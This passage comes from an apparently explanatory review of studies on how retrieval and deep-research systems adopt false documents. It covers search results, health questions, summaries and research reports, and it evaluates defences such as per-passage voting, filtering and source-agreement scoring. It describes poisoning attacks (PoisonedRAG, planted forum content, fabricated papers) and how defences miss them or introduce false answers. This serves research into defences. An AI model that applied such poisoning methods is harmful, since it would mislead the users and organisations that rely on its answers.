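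Labels on the sources helped even less. When each search result carried a reliability label and the prompt told the models to take it into account, adoption was 70% with "low" and 75% with "high", about the same as with no label. Whether the label named Reuters or Reddit as the source made almost no difference. Without the instruction to consider them, labels had no reliable effect. Someone would also have to identify which results deserve a low label, and a system that could identify them could leave them out.

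Extra training did not solve the problem either. The most consistent method showed models pairs of responses to the same false result and rewarded the one that did not adopt it. At best, this lowered the rate at which models adopted false results by about 5 percentage points.

### Health questions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) focused on medical treatments, a subject on which developers train models to resist misinformation. It used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The model answered each question first with no document, then with a single document. Some documents were real web pages or news stories that assessors had judged helpful or harmful. Others were false texts written by a language model, and the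 most damaging were those it wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

The table shows how often the answers agreed with the medical evidence when the question had neutral wording.

| Model and subject | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document by a person | Most damaging AI-written document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86% | 95% | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5, other health | 82% | 99% | 43% | 3% |
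| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86% | 95% | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1, other health | 89% | 98% | 38% | 4% |

The study doesn't report override rates, but its accuracy figures give a rough minimum. On general health questions, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time alone and 43% of the time with a harmful document written by a person. Even if GPT-5 would have given all the remaining correct answers alone, the documents displaced nearly half of its correct answers. The same calculation gives about 97% for the most damaging AI-written documents. Both figures are approximate because some questions had more documents than others.

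Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the large gap between the two subjects arose because developers put more effort into countering COVID-19 misinformation, or because models saw more discussion of it in training. Both explanations are plausible, but the COVID-19 documents came from news stories and the others from general web pages, and the news stories may have been less persuasive.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of the general health questions correctly when the user's phrasing leaned towards the truth, and 67% when it leaned the other way. When the prompt included a document, the wording mattered less than the document did. Adding a second, helpful document had a much larger effect than the wording. With the most damaging AI-written texts and phrasing that leaned towards the truth, the second document raised GPT-4.1's accuracy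 on these questions from 2% to between 39% and 45%, which still left more than half the answers wrong.

### Why other tests find more resistance

In some experiments, models seem much harder to mislead. The paper on the DisarmRAG attack reports that sceptical instructions cut the average success rate of older attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%, a fall of 60 percentage points. The best instruction in the study by Yang and colleagues lowered adoption by about 10 points. At least four things could explain the difference.

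One is the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions, but in none of them did they tell the model that the source may be false. They told it to check in Compare and Verify, and to report any conflict honestly in Disclose. A blunter warning might well work better, but it might also make models reject more correct sources.

Plausibility is another factor. The false texts from PoisonedRAG, one of the older attacks, had little effect on GPT-4o in the medical test by Choi and colleagues. An instruction to be sceptical is most likely to help when the false text looks odd, so it may help less against something as plausible as a former chancellor's name in an ordinary search result.

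Instructions don't help every model equally. On the search questions where the false answer reached the model under both conditions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B adopted that answer 11 points less often with Verify. GPT-5.4 nano adopted it about 3 points more often, although that increase could be chance. An average over two or three models could therefore vary widely depending on which models are included.

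The last factor is the subject, because a model's knowledge is broader and firmer on some subjects than on others. Models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than those about other treatments, and wrong sums better than wrong logarithms.

These factors vary together across studies, and nobody has separated them in a single experiment. Neither 22% nor 68% should be taken as the rate at which models in general repeat false sources. The search results in the study by Yang and colleagues are probably the better guide for a question that few pages cover, because in both cases the false answer is plausible and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. They are likely to overestimate how often models repeat false sources on a well-covered question, where correct pages would contradict the false one.

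### Should models trust their own knowledge more?

A model that ignored its sources completely would have an override rate of zero. Wu and colleagues point out that any test containing only false sources will give such a model a perfect score, however useless it is when the sources are right. So although sources often displace correct answers, a low override rate on such a test doesn't show that models should rely more on what they learned in training.

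FreshQA shows the cost. The six models in the instruction test averaged 53% without search and 94% with unaltered search results. Suppose a share f of questions brings back false results, and suppose pessimistically that the model gets all of those wrong. Searching is still better than memory as long as

0.94 × (1 − f) > 0.53

which holds until f reaches about 44%. Few collections are that bad. The limit falls as a model's own knowledge improves, and it would be far lower for facts that never change. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not when the question is about a drug dose.

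The Compare instruction mildly encouraged this kind of self-reliance, and it worked better on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones. On unchanging facts, it cut adoption of false search results from 73% to 60% and lowered accuracy with correct results by less than 2 points. On fast-changing facts, adoption fell only from 80% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by nearly 4 points. One Qwen model's accuracy with correct results fell much further, from 91% to 72%. Far fewer false results reached that model under the instruction, so it had probably begun to answer from memory without searching.

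When a source conflicts with a model's memory, often the only reason is that the world has changed since the model was trained. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) describes a set of real Google results that human annotators labelled by type of conflict. The labels included freshness (the answer has changed over time), complementary information and conflicting opinions. If a model was trained before an election, every accurate report of the result will conflict with its memory. The model's confidence doesn't help here, because it may be as high for an outdated answer as for a current one.

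Making a model's trust more selective is a better aim than increasing it. The model could give its own answer more weight when it is confident and the fact doesn't change over time, and defer to the source on prices, office-holders and recent events. The results for Compare suggest that this would preserve some correct answers about Laika without losing many about chancellors.

It would not help with the supplier contract, because the model has no answer of its own there. The model can judge only whether the figure is plausible, and thirty days is an ordinary notice period.

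## What summaries and research reports do with a false source

The employee who asked about the notice period knew which fact she was relying on. The manager who asked for a summary of the same contract let the model choose the facts, and probably won't notice what it left out. To write the summary, the model has to select what matters, shorten it, combine passages on the same point, and name or omit the source of each statement. A false fact can drop out during these steps, or it can look more reliable in the summary than it did in the source.

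### From the document to the summary

If the manager wants only the prices, the summary leaves out the termination clause and the altered figure does no harm. But a general summary of a contract would normally include the notice period. A summary can also leave out evidence that a statement is false. Suppose an appendix to the supplier contract still gives the original 90 days because whoever altered the clause missed it. Someone reading the whole file might notice the conflict, but they wouldn't see it in a summary that takes the notice period from the main clause alone.

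Long documents probably make this worse. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On SciNews, a set of research papers with summaries for the general public, AI judges rated the human summaries as more informative, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points for the longest third.

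Shortening a text often removes the words that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary turned a claim about some of the patients into a claim about patients in general, moved a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so least often, in 20% of cases or fewer. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same medical articles.

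Asking for accuracy didn't help. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate was 45% with a plain request for a summary and 60% when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. These models are now old, and a change of tense doesn't always mislead readers. But a more recent survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one reason the pattern might persist. The models surveyed rated unqualified scientific generalisations more highly than laypeople or experts did.

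Sometimes the text given to a model already lacks the paper's hedges. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model could judge a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The test used one model and a small set of journals. Still, many papers are behind paywalls, so the abstract may be all a model can access.

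In the contract case, the hedge might be a margin note in the copy, such as "30 days, legal to confirm". A summary that gives the termination period as 30 days copies the figure correctly but omits the only sign that something was wrong with it.

A summary that merges several documents can also hide disagreements between them. If the company had also indexed the signed contract, a good summary would give both figures and name the file behind each. A worse one would give 30 days and cite both files, or pick one figure and leave out the other. Systems often lose track of which documents support a statement. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) tested this on statements that two or more documents supported. Its method recovered 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for an earlier method. When a summary leaves out supporting sources, a reader can't easily tell whether a claim rests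 on one document or several, and someone correcting the files could miss a document that contains the same error.

A model can produce a false statement even from true sources if it combines them badly. If another contract with the same supplier allows 30 days' notice, the model might attach that figure to the wrong contract. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested search agents by adding accurate evidence about a neighbouring question. On the XBench benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch gave the answer to the neighbouring question 27% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 23%. Across all 12 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points.

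Summaries often leave out the name of the source too. A manager who reads "Termination: 30 days' written notice" can't tell that the figure came from an uploaded copy and not from the signed original. Another model that works from the summary can't tell either. In the tool experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents that saw only a sub-agent's summaries repeated a false main claim in 40.1% of cases. A system that keeps notes between sessions may also shorten the same statement several times.

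### One reliable source and one unreliable source

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models leave unreliable material out of summaries. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model's training data could have covered them. They used GPT-4o to write documents about each one in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and a rambling text with no author. Each document contained a fact that the others did not.

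The model received a reliable document, an unreliable one, and some irrelevant texts. Every document had a web address, and the prompt included an instruction to discard less trustworthy sources. Another model then checked whether the fact from the unreliable document appeared in the summary. The table shows how often it did, averaged over the three reliable sources.

| Unreliable source | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
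|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 63% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| 4chan | 7% | 26% | 28% | 48% |
| Fan fiction | 14% | 39% | 38% | 52% |
| No author | 9% | 28% | 28% | 43% |

The Reddit figures are the least worrying, because a forum post may well be true and the researchers class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. Using fan fiction is harder to excuse. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, used it in about half of its summaries even after being told to ignore such sources.

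On another task in the same test, o3 had to answer a question about a fact for which Britannica and a fan-fiction story gave different values, and it got the answer wrong only 2.8% of the time. When it wrote a summary from Britannica and a fan-fiction story, the story's fact got in 48.7% of the time. This is probably because the two documents covered different facts, so nothing contradicted the story and o3 could include both facts without choosing between them. When the fan fiction was the only source with an answer to a question, o3 repeated it 99.8% of the time instead of declining to answer.

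A direct contradiction between documents prompts a model to consider which source is better. But many false statements are additions that no other document mentions, so a model summarizing a false document may not question them.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also describe a case where a warning in a model's reasoning was missing from its summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Wikipedia-style article about an agency and a fan-fiction story about the same agency. Its reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source and should be used only if something else corroborated it. Nothing did, but the draft still mentioned that the agency might fund local resilience projects. The final summary went further and named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story. It kept the word "may" but omitted that the programme came from fan fiction.

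The rates in the table may be somewhat too high as a measure of how often the models would mislead readers. The scoring counted any appearance of the unreliable fact, presumably even in a summary that attributed it to a fan-fiction story. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and some occasionally suspected that the material was fictional. In real research the documents would be longer and more numerous, and the false ones might be harder to recognise than a short story.

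### Research reports

Deep-research systems break a question into parts, run many searches, take notes and write a long report with citations. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what these systems do with a false document that looks credible.

The researchers took 100 research tasks and had a model invent one specific false conclusion for each. One task asked how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst when they don't know which way the molecule is facing. The false conclusion was that a new feature in the chemistry program Gaussian solves the problem and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. The model then wrote papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts supporting the conclusion, and attributed them to institutions with high, medium or low authority.

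The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search agreed that it was misleading, which left 5,933 documents. People also checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative sources and confirmed that they were false. The researchers added the documents to the search results of two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without publishing them. Each system ran with three different models.

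A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. Quoting, mentioning or rejecting the conclusion didn't count, so this test is stricter than the SMeL Test. DeepSeek-V4 Pro classified the reports, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

No report reached the false conclusions without the false documents, which is unsurprising given how specific those conclusions were. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports reached them. The figure was 61.0% with three false documents and 58.3% with five, so the first document accounted for nearly all of the effect.

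Zhu and colleagues also separated how often a system found a false document from how often it adopted the conclusion afterwards:

share of false reports = (share of tasks where the system retrieved a false document) × (adoption rate after retrieval)

This holds exactly here because no report reached the false conclusion without retrieving one of the false documents. The table shows the results with up to three false documents written in the style of papers from high-authority institutions.

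| System | Model | Retrieved a false document | Adoption rate after retrieval | Reports with the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 81% | 76% |
| DeerFlow | Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 62% | 60% |
| DeerFlow | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 68% | 65% |
| WebThinker | Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76% | 55% |
| WebThinker | Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51% | 50% |
| WebThinker | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65% | 60% |

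Intern-S1-Pro did better with WebThinker than with DeerFlow, mostly because it came across the false documents less often. When it did find them, it was nearly as likely to accept them as true. All three models in the table could build a report on a false document, even though they were among the five that had classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check them.

The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as files. The system adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Uploading the documents may have made them look more trustworthy, since people don't usually upload files they want a system to treat as unreliable.

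The false document's appearance also mattered in the open-source systems. When it was styled as a paper, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 37.5% when it was styled as a social media post. Reducing the institution's authority from high to low cut the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The main results come from the most persuasive combination, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary web page with a mistake in it.

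The timing of the false document made the largest difference. When it appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it appeared after the last search, just before the system wrote the report. Later research gives a system the chance to find better evidence or drop the false claim. WebThinker condenses what it reads and edits the report section by section, which Zhu and colleagues think may filter out some false material. But condensing notes isn't a dependable filter, because they also found cases where WebThinker stored a false claim early and used it when writing the report.

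The position of the false documents in the search results hardly mattered. The rate was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one false article at the top of the results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, while people using the same search tool still scored 93%. The GPT-5 figures compare having a false article in first place with having none at all, so they don't show how much the top position itself contributed to the drop.

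Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, where the rates were 60% to 76% without either. Telling the system to treat everything it found as unverified lowered them to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report lowered them to between 20% and 58%, but this agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. With Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% with both defences together, slightly higher than with either alone.

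### Documents that target a question or a single fact

A false document that answers a whole research question is convenient for testing, but most errors are smaller. *Poisoning the Well*, a post from the business software company Salesforce, compares both kinds of error. It uses 641 difficult questions that require several searches, and a collection of more than 100,000 genuine documents. One version of the test added a single document per question that met every condition in the question but named a wrong answer. The other divided each question into three facts and added a false document about each fact.

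With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the first method produced the wrong answer the researchers wanted in 22.9% of cases, and the second in 18.5%. So a document doesn't have to address the user's whole question to lead an agent to the wrong answer. This matters for honest mistakes, because someone who gets a date wrong isn't thinking about what a stranger will later ask. However, the comparison favors the second method, because it used three times as many documents and the researchers took the facts from the questions. A random error in a collection would match a user's question much less often.

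When the researchers put the question-specific document into the search results, about 80% of the answers were wrong in the intended way. If the document misled the agent just as often when the agent found it by itself, the agent must have found it for roughly 29% of the questions (0.229 ÷ 0.80). The search therefore filtered out many more false documents than the model did. After reading a false document, the agents searched less and reported more confidence in their answers, even when they found nothing to support it. Even without false documents, gpt-oss-120b answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly, so in most cases there was no correct answer to displace.

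On the open web, one page can affect many reports. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), from Cornell Tech, points out that agents split a question into several searches, and some forum and discussion pages come up repeatedly in searches on the same topic. According to Search Engine Land, the researchers tested the full attack on three open-source systems. They didn't test it on OpenAI's or Google's products because that would have required publishing altered content online.

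### Why faithfulness scores miss the problem

Developers often check summaries with an automatic faithfulness score. Software splits the summary into separate claims, compares each one with the source and calculates

faithfulness score = (claims that the source supports) / (claims in the summary)

If the manager's summary makes ten claims and copies all of them correctly from the altered contract, it scores 100%. The score would fall to 90% if the model had written 90 days instead of the altered contract's 30.

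Liu and colleagues found that scoring summaries only against their source can reverse a ranking even when nobody has tampered with the source. They ran four automatic checkers on human and AI summaries from five datasets. When the checkers could use both the source and the web, the human summaries scored higher. When the checkers could use only the source, the human summaries still scored higher on four datasets, but on SciNews they scored 0.689 while the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. People who explain research to the public often add background that isn't in the paper, and the source-only check counted this as unsupported even when it was true.

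Adding web search doesn't necessarily correct the score when the source is false. In the main test by Liu and colleagues, the source document remained part of the evidence, so a false claim in it could still count as support. This was reasonable because they were not studying false sources.

*DREAM* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating research reports, tested the problem more directly with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a correct version and a plausible false one, both with matching citations. The test gradually replaced the correct claims with false ones. A score based on citations didn't change even when every claim was false, while a score that checked the claims against outside knowledge fell as the share of false claims rose. With only 15 pairs, the test is a demonstration and doesn't measure how well such checks work in practice.

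More detailed scoring schemes can also miss errors in the source. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) sorts claims about places by whether they come from the supplied briefing and whether they are correct, but it has no category for a claim that accurately repeats a false briefing. In its example, the briefing records 79 restaurants, and a model that gives another number has misread it. If 79 were wrong, a model that repeated it would still get credit for a correct reading.

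A grader using the strict definition in *Averaging Bias* would penalise even a useful warning. If the model noted that the company's other supplier contracts all require 90 days, that sentence would fail because the altered copy doesn't mention those contracts, even though it might be the most valuable sentence on the page.

Faithfulness scores can also miss omissions. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, points out that a model can score almost perfectly by saying almost nothing, and proposes also scoring how many of the relevant facts a text covers. He tested this on Formula 1 race data, where he could list every fact that mattered to a decision. A coverage score might catch a summary that left out the 90 days in the appendix. But if the list of relevant facts came from the altered clause, the summary would score higher for including 30 days.

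A checker with web search may find independent evidence about a public fact, but it would find nothing about the notice period in the supplier contract. A checker that searched the company's files would find the altered copy.

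## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

Suppose the checker finds five files that mention the notice period, and all five give 30 days. Whether their agreement confirms the figure depends on where the files came from.

A second source corroborates a statement if it agrees with the first and probably wouldn't have agreed if the statement were false. This requires some independence. Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. If five clerks each read the signed contract and typed the notice period into separate databases, their entries would be roughly independent. Copies of the altered contract that five people saved to different folders would not be, because they all contain the same change from 90 days to 30.

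### Five sources or one

Suppose each of five independent sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all wrong sources give the same wrong answer. Honest mistakes often differ from one another, so this is a pessimistic assumption for them, but it fits deliberate falsification well. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of the sources are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

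If five sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five copy one source with that same error rate, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The error rate can be just as high when only some of them copy.

| Where the five sources come from | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
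| Five separate origins | 0.9% |
| Two share an origin, three are independent | 2.8% |
| Three share an origin, two are independent | 10% |
| All five share an origin | 10% |

Three sources with a shared origin are already a majority, so the two independent ones can never change the result.

The altered contract could easily spread in this way. One employee saves it to a project folder, another attaches it to an email, and the manager files the summary. If the company also indexes the signed original, a count of files might come out five to one for 30 days, although the six files have only two origins.

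The supplier's own copy would be much better evidence. It also comes from the signed contract, but it predates the alteration, so it can't contain the altered figure. Sources can therefore be independent with respect to one error and not another, because the supplier's copy would still repeat any mistake the lawyers made before signing.

### Answering from each passage alone

A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so a persuasive false passage can affect what it makes of the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed keeping the passages apart. The models they used are long out of date, but researchers still compare new defences with their system, RobustRAG. It works in three steps:

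1. The search returns a fixed number of passages, ten in the main tests.
2. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. The software combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a vote. Free-text answers are harder to vote on because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. The software picks out keywords, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps the common ones. A false passage that repeats a wrong name twenty times can therefore add only one to that name's count. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

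Voting also makes a guarantee possible. Let m be the largest number of false passages that might be present. The result can't change if, among the genuine passages that remain,

(votes for the leading answer) − (votes for the runner-up) > m

For example, suppose one of ten passages is false. Of the nine genuine ones, six lead the model to answer Everest, two lead it to answer K2, and one leads to no answer. Everest is four votes ahead, so it would still win if the false passage gave K2 a third vote. This holds whatever the false passage contains, even if its writer knows exactly how the system works. For free text, the researchers instead checked every set of keywords that the false passages could cause the software to keep.

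With one false passage in ten, the model Mistral-7B was guaranteed to answer at least 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and at least 38% of short-answer questions from the same set, whatever the false passage contained. When tested against an actual attack, PoisonedRAG, the system answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

### Where the guarantee ends

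The share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer falls as the number of false passages (m) rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are false. Xiang and colleagues argue that this limit is unavoidable if a system relies only on the passages, because useful genuine passages must outnumber false ones. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested keyword voting adapted from RobustRAG well past that limit, using prompts in which all five passages were PoisonedRAG texts. The attacker's answer appeared in 91 of 100 responses, compared with 96 without the defence.

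Software that looks for an unusual gap between the passages' search scores had a similar problem. With one false passage, it caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the attacker's answer. With five, it caught none of 96. A false passage stands out among genuine ones, but not when all the passages are false.

The guarantee also doesn't account for where the passages came from. Five copies of the altered contract get five votes, even if nobody planted the copies. If an honest mistake has spread to most of the genuine passages, voting favors the mistake.

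Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that depend on several of them. One file might name the company's paper supplier and another might give that supplier's notice period, but neither alone answers a question about the notice period for paper. Xiang and colleagues did not test such questions, but suggest breaking them into simpler ones. Their system can also read passages in small groups, although one false passage can then corrupt its group's answer.

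### Filtering out passages that do not fit

Another approach is to remove suspicious passages and let the model read the rest together. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters:

- The similarity filter turns the retrieved passages into vectors with a second model, sorts them into three clusters, and keeps the largest.
- The wording filter removes passages whose opening words overlap heavily with the question, as the texts in the standard PoisonedRAG attack do.
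- The consistency filter asks a model to answer from its own knowledge, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update. If the model isn't confident, the passage stays.

By default, the consistency filter runs only when the other two disagree. The researchers tested this version with GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 questions from each of three sets, with 50 retrieved passages and five false texts per question.

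| Question set | Attack success rate without the filters | With the filters | Correct answers without the filters | With the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

Agreement between passages accounts for little of these large improvements. On Natural Questions, the similarity filter alone lowered the attack success rate to 33%, while the wording filter alone lowered it to 4%. When the researchers rephrased the openings of the false texts, the wording filter caught almost none of them and the success rate rose to 32%. Running the consistency filter on every question lowered the success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

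The system also needs plenty of passages. When the search returned only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues explain that clustering is unreliable with so few passages. If all five are false, the system also has no genuine cluster to keep.

TRIS wasn't clearly better than RobustRAG either. In a test of only 30 HotpotQA questions, a simplified version of RobustRAG with a well-chosen threshold had an attack success rate of 3% and answered 67% of questions correctly. Its main disadvantage was that it called the model more than 30 times per question.

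None of the three filters would be likely to catch the altered contract. Copies with 30 days and 90 days are nearly identical, so they would probably be grouped in the same cluster. The termination clause doesn't repeat the user's question, and the model has no answer of its own to compare it with.

### Scoring sources by how well they predict one another

Simple voting rewards sources for agreeing even when their agreement has nothing to do with the truth. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) try to reward only agreement that carries information. They include a page in the summary only if it scores well enough, so that website owners gain more from accuracy than from manipulation.

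Their software splits the sources into two groups at random, writes a draft summary of each group, and breaks the drafts into separate claims. It judges each source on claims from the other group, so that no source can influence its own test. A model then records whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it, or doesn't address it. For each pair of sources, the score is

(how often they agree on the same claim) − (how often their positions match on different claims)

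Two pages that contradict every claim agree on each one, but their positions also match when compared on different claims, so they score zero. Two pages that support the same half of the claims and contradict the other half score about 0.5. The software averages these scores for each source, removes sources below a threshold, and writes the final summary from the remaining sources.

If the sources are independent, the expected score for a pair is

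2π(1 − π) × α₁α₂ × η₁η₂

Here π is the share of claims that are true, α is how often a source takes a position, and η is the probability that a source supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. Suppose half the claims are true and both sources always take a position and are right 90% of the time. Each η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. A source whose positions don't depend on whether a claim is true has an η of zero, so its expected score is zero.

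This is the basis for a proof that honest reporting gives a source its highest expected score. The proof holds only if the other sources are informative on average. Without this condition, two sources that both tend to support false claims earn a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

It also assumes that sources don't copy one another. Suppose a page supports a random half of the claims, and another page copies it exactly. The two pages always agree when compared on the same claim and agree half the time when compared on different claims, so they score 0.5. Two honest, independent sources that are right 90% of the time score only 0.32.

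Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates break this assumption and recommend removing them first. That is sensible for reposted articles but could be risky for contracts. The altered copy and a scan of the signed original differ by only one number, so software might treat them as duplicates and keep the wrong one.

In the main tests, each question came with five correct texts of varying detail, one deceptive text, and one containing hidden instructions. The method's summaries gave the right answer for 72.3% of Natural Questions items, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary summary and 38.6% for one that kept only claims with majority support. On the ClashEval questions, the figures were 77.1%, 15.6% and 38.4%. However, all the correct texts for a question were rewrites or summaries of the same reference passage, so the tests can't show whether the method distinguishes independent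 agreement from copying.

The method did resist one kind of coordination. When four sources contradicted every claim, it scored them close to zero, and 74.2% of the summaries were correct. With a simple majority score, those four sources ranked highest, and only 9.5% of the summaries were correct. But real false sources are rarely wrong about everything. The altered contract agrees with the genuine one on prices, delivery dates and names, so it would score well on those details, and its one false number would end up in the summary.

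A small test on 43 questions with real web pages supports the same conclusion. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, but deceptive sources scored 0.047 on average, barely below the lowest-scoring truthful group at 0.049. The method gave pages with hidden instructions a much lower average score of 0.021.

### Fewer successful attacks and new wrong answers

Most studies of these defences report the attack success rate before and after the defence is applied. Dahal and Xiong show that this comparison can miss cases where the defence introduces the attacker's answer. They recorded four answers to each question, with and without false passages and with and without the defence, so that they could count the attacker's answers that the defence removed separately from those it introduced.

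One of the defences was TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between the remaining passages and the model's own knowledge. In one test with a single false passage per question, it lowered the number of responses containing the attacker's answer from 66 to 55 out of 100. It removed the attacker's answer from 21 responses but introduced it into 10 others.

Another test was designed so that the model would give the false answer only if it combined a planted passage with a genuine one. Few cases strictly worked that way, and a planted passage alone could produce 17 of the 27 responses that contained the false answer. The table shows each defence's results on the 311 questions.

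| Defence | False answers removed | False answers introduced | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27 |
| Keyword voting adapted from RobustRAG | 13 | 11 | 25 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 12 | 6 | 21 |
| TrustRAG | 10 | 20 | 37 |

TrustRAG stopped 10 of 27 successful attacks, but users would have seen the false answer more often with the defence than without it.

The count of 37 probably overstates how many users were misled, because it includes responses that mention the false answer but reject it, as does the count in the PoisonedRAG paper. In a similar test on HotpotQA, TrustRAG appeared to remove 20 false answers and introduce 20. The researchers read all 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the response mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

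Counting only responses that endorse the false answer changes the conclusion about TrustRAG. By an AI judge's count, endorsements in that test fell from 35 to 11 out of 100. The instruction to be cautious instead raised them to 61, although it had seemed helpful in the table above. The test used Llama-3-8B, a small and old model, so the result doesn't show that warnings generally backfire.

Even a careful count of endorsements misses wrong answers other than the one the attacker wanted. For a question about which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand involves cattle worship, the correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker's was Pongal, but the model answered Govatsa Dwadashi. That counts as a failed attack even though the user is still misinformed. A defence can also avoid false answers by being vague. In a test on 200 HotpotQA questions without any false passages, the judge couldn't tell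 whether TrustRAG's response was correct for 147 of them.

Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to a common setup, so their figures do not fairly rank the original systems. Their method of counting is still the right one for a company choosing a defence, because it also shows when a defence damages answers that were fine without it.

### When the only correct source disagrees

Suppose an amendment signed last week cut the notice period in the supplier contract to 60 days. Ten older files give 90 days, and one new file gives 60. A system that favours the majority would reject the only current document. Critics of these methods have a good case here, because corrections and breaking news usually appear in few sources at first.

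Jiang and colleagues largely accept the objection. Their method doesn't penalise a source for adding something the others don't mention, so new information can survive if it doesn't contradict them. But if ten sources give one answer and a single source gives another, they see no reason within the method to prefer the single source. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation.

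Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent, so weighing it correctly requires knowing where they came from. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. If a source that is wrong 10% of the time gives one answer, the odds are 9 to 1 that the answer is right. If ten independent sources of this kind agree, the odds rise to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, but with ten copies of one source they stay at 9 to 1. Now suppose a more careful source, wrong only 1% of the time, gives the other answer. Taken alone, it would be right with odds of 99 to 1. Its answer is still almost certainly wrong if the ten sources are independent, but it is more likely to be right, by 11 to 1, if they are copies. A simple vote would choose the ten sources' answer in both cases.

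The ten older files correctly describe the contract as it stood when they were written, but they aren't evidence of what the parties signed in last week's amendment. Dates would help a system account for this, but Xiang and colleagues don't treat timestamps as reliable, because an attacker can falsify them. Preferring the newest document would also favour a forged memo announcing a shorter notice period.

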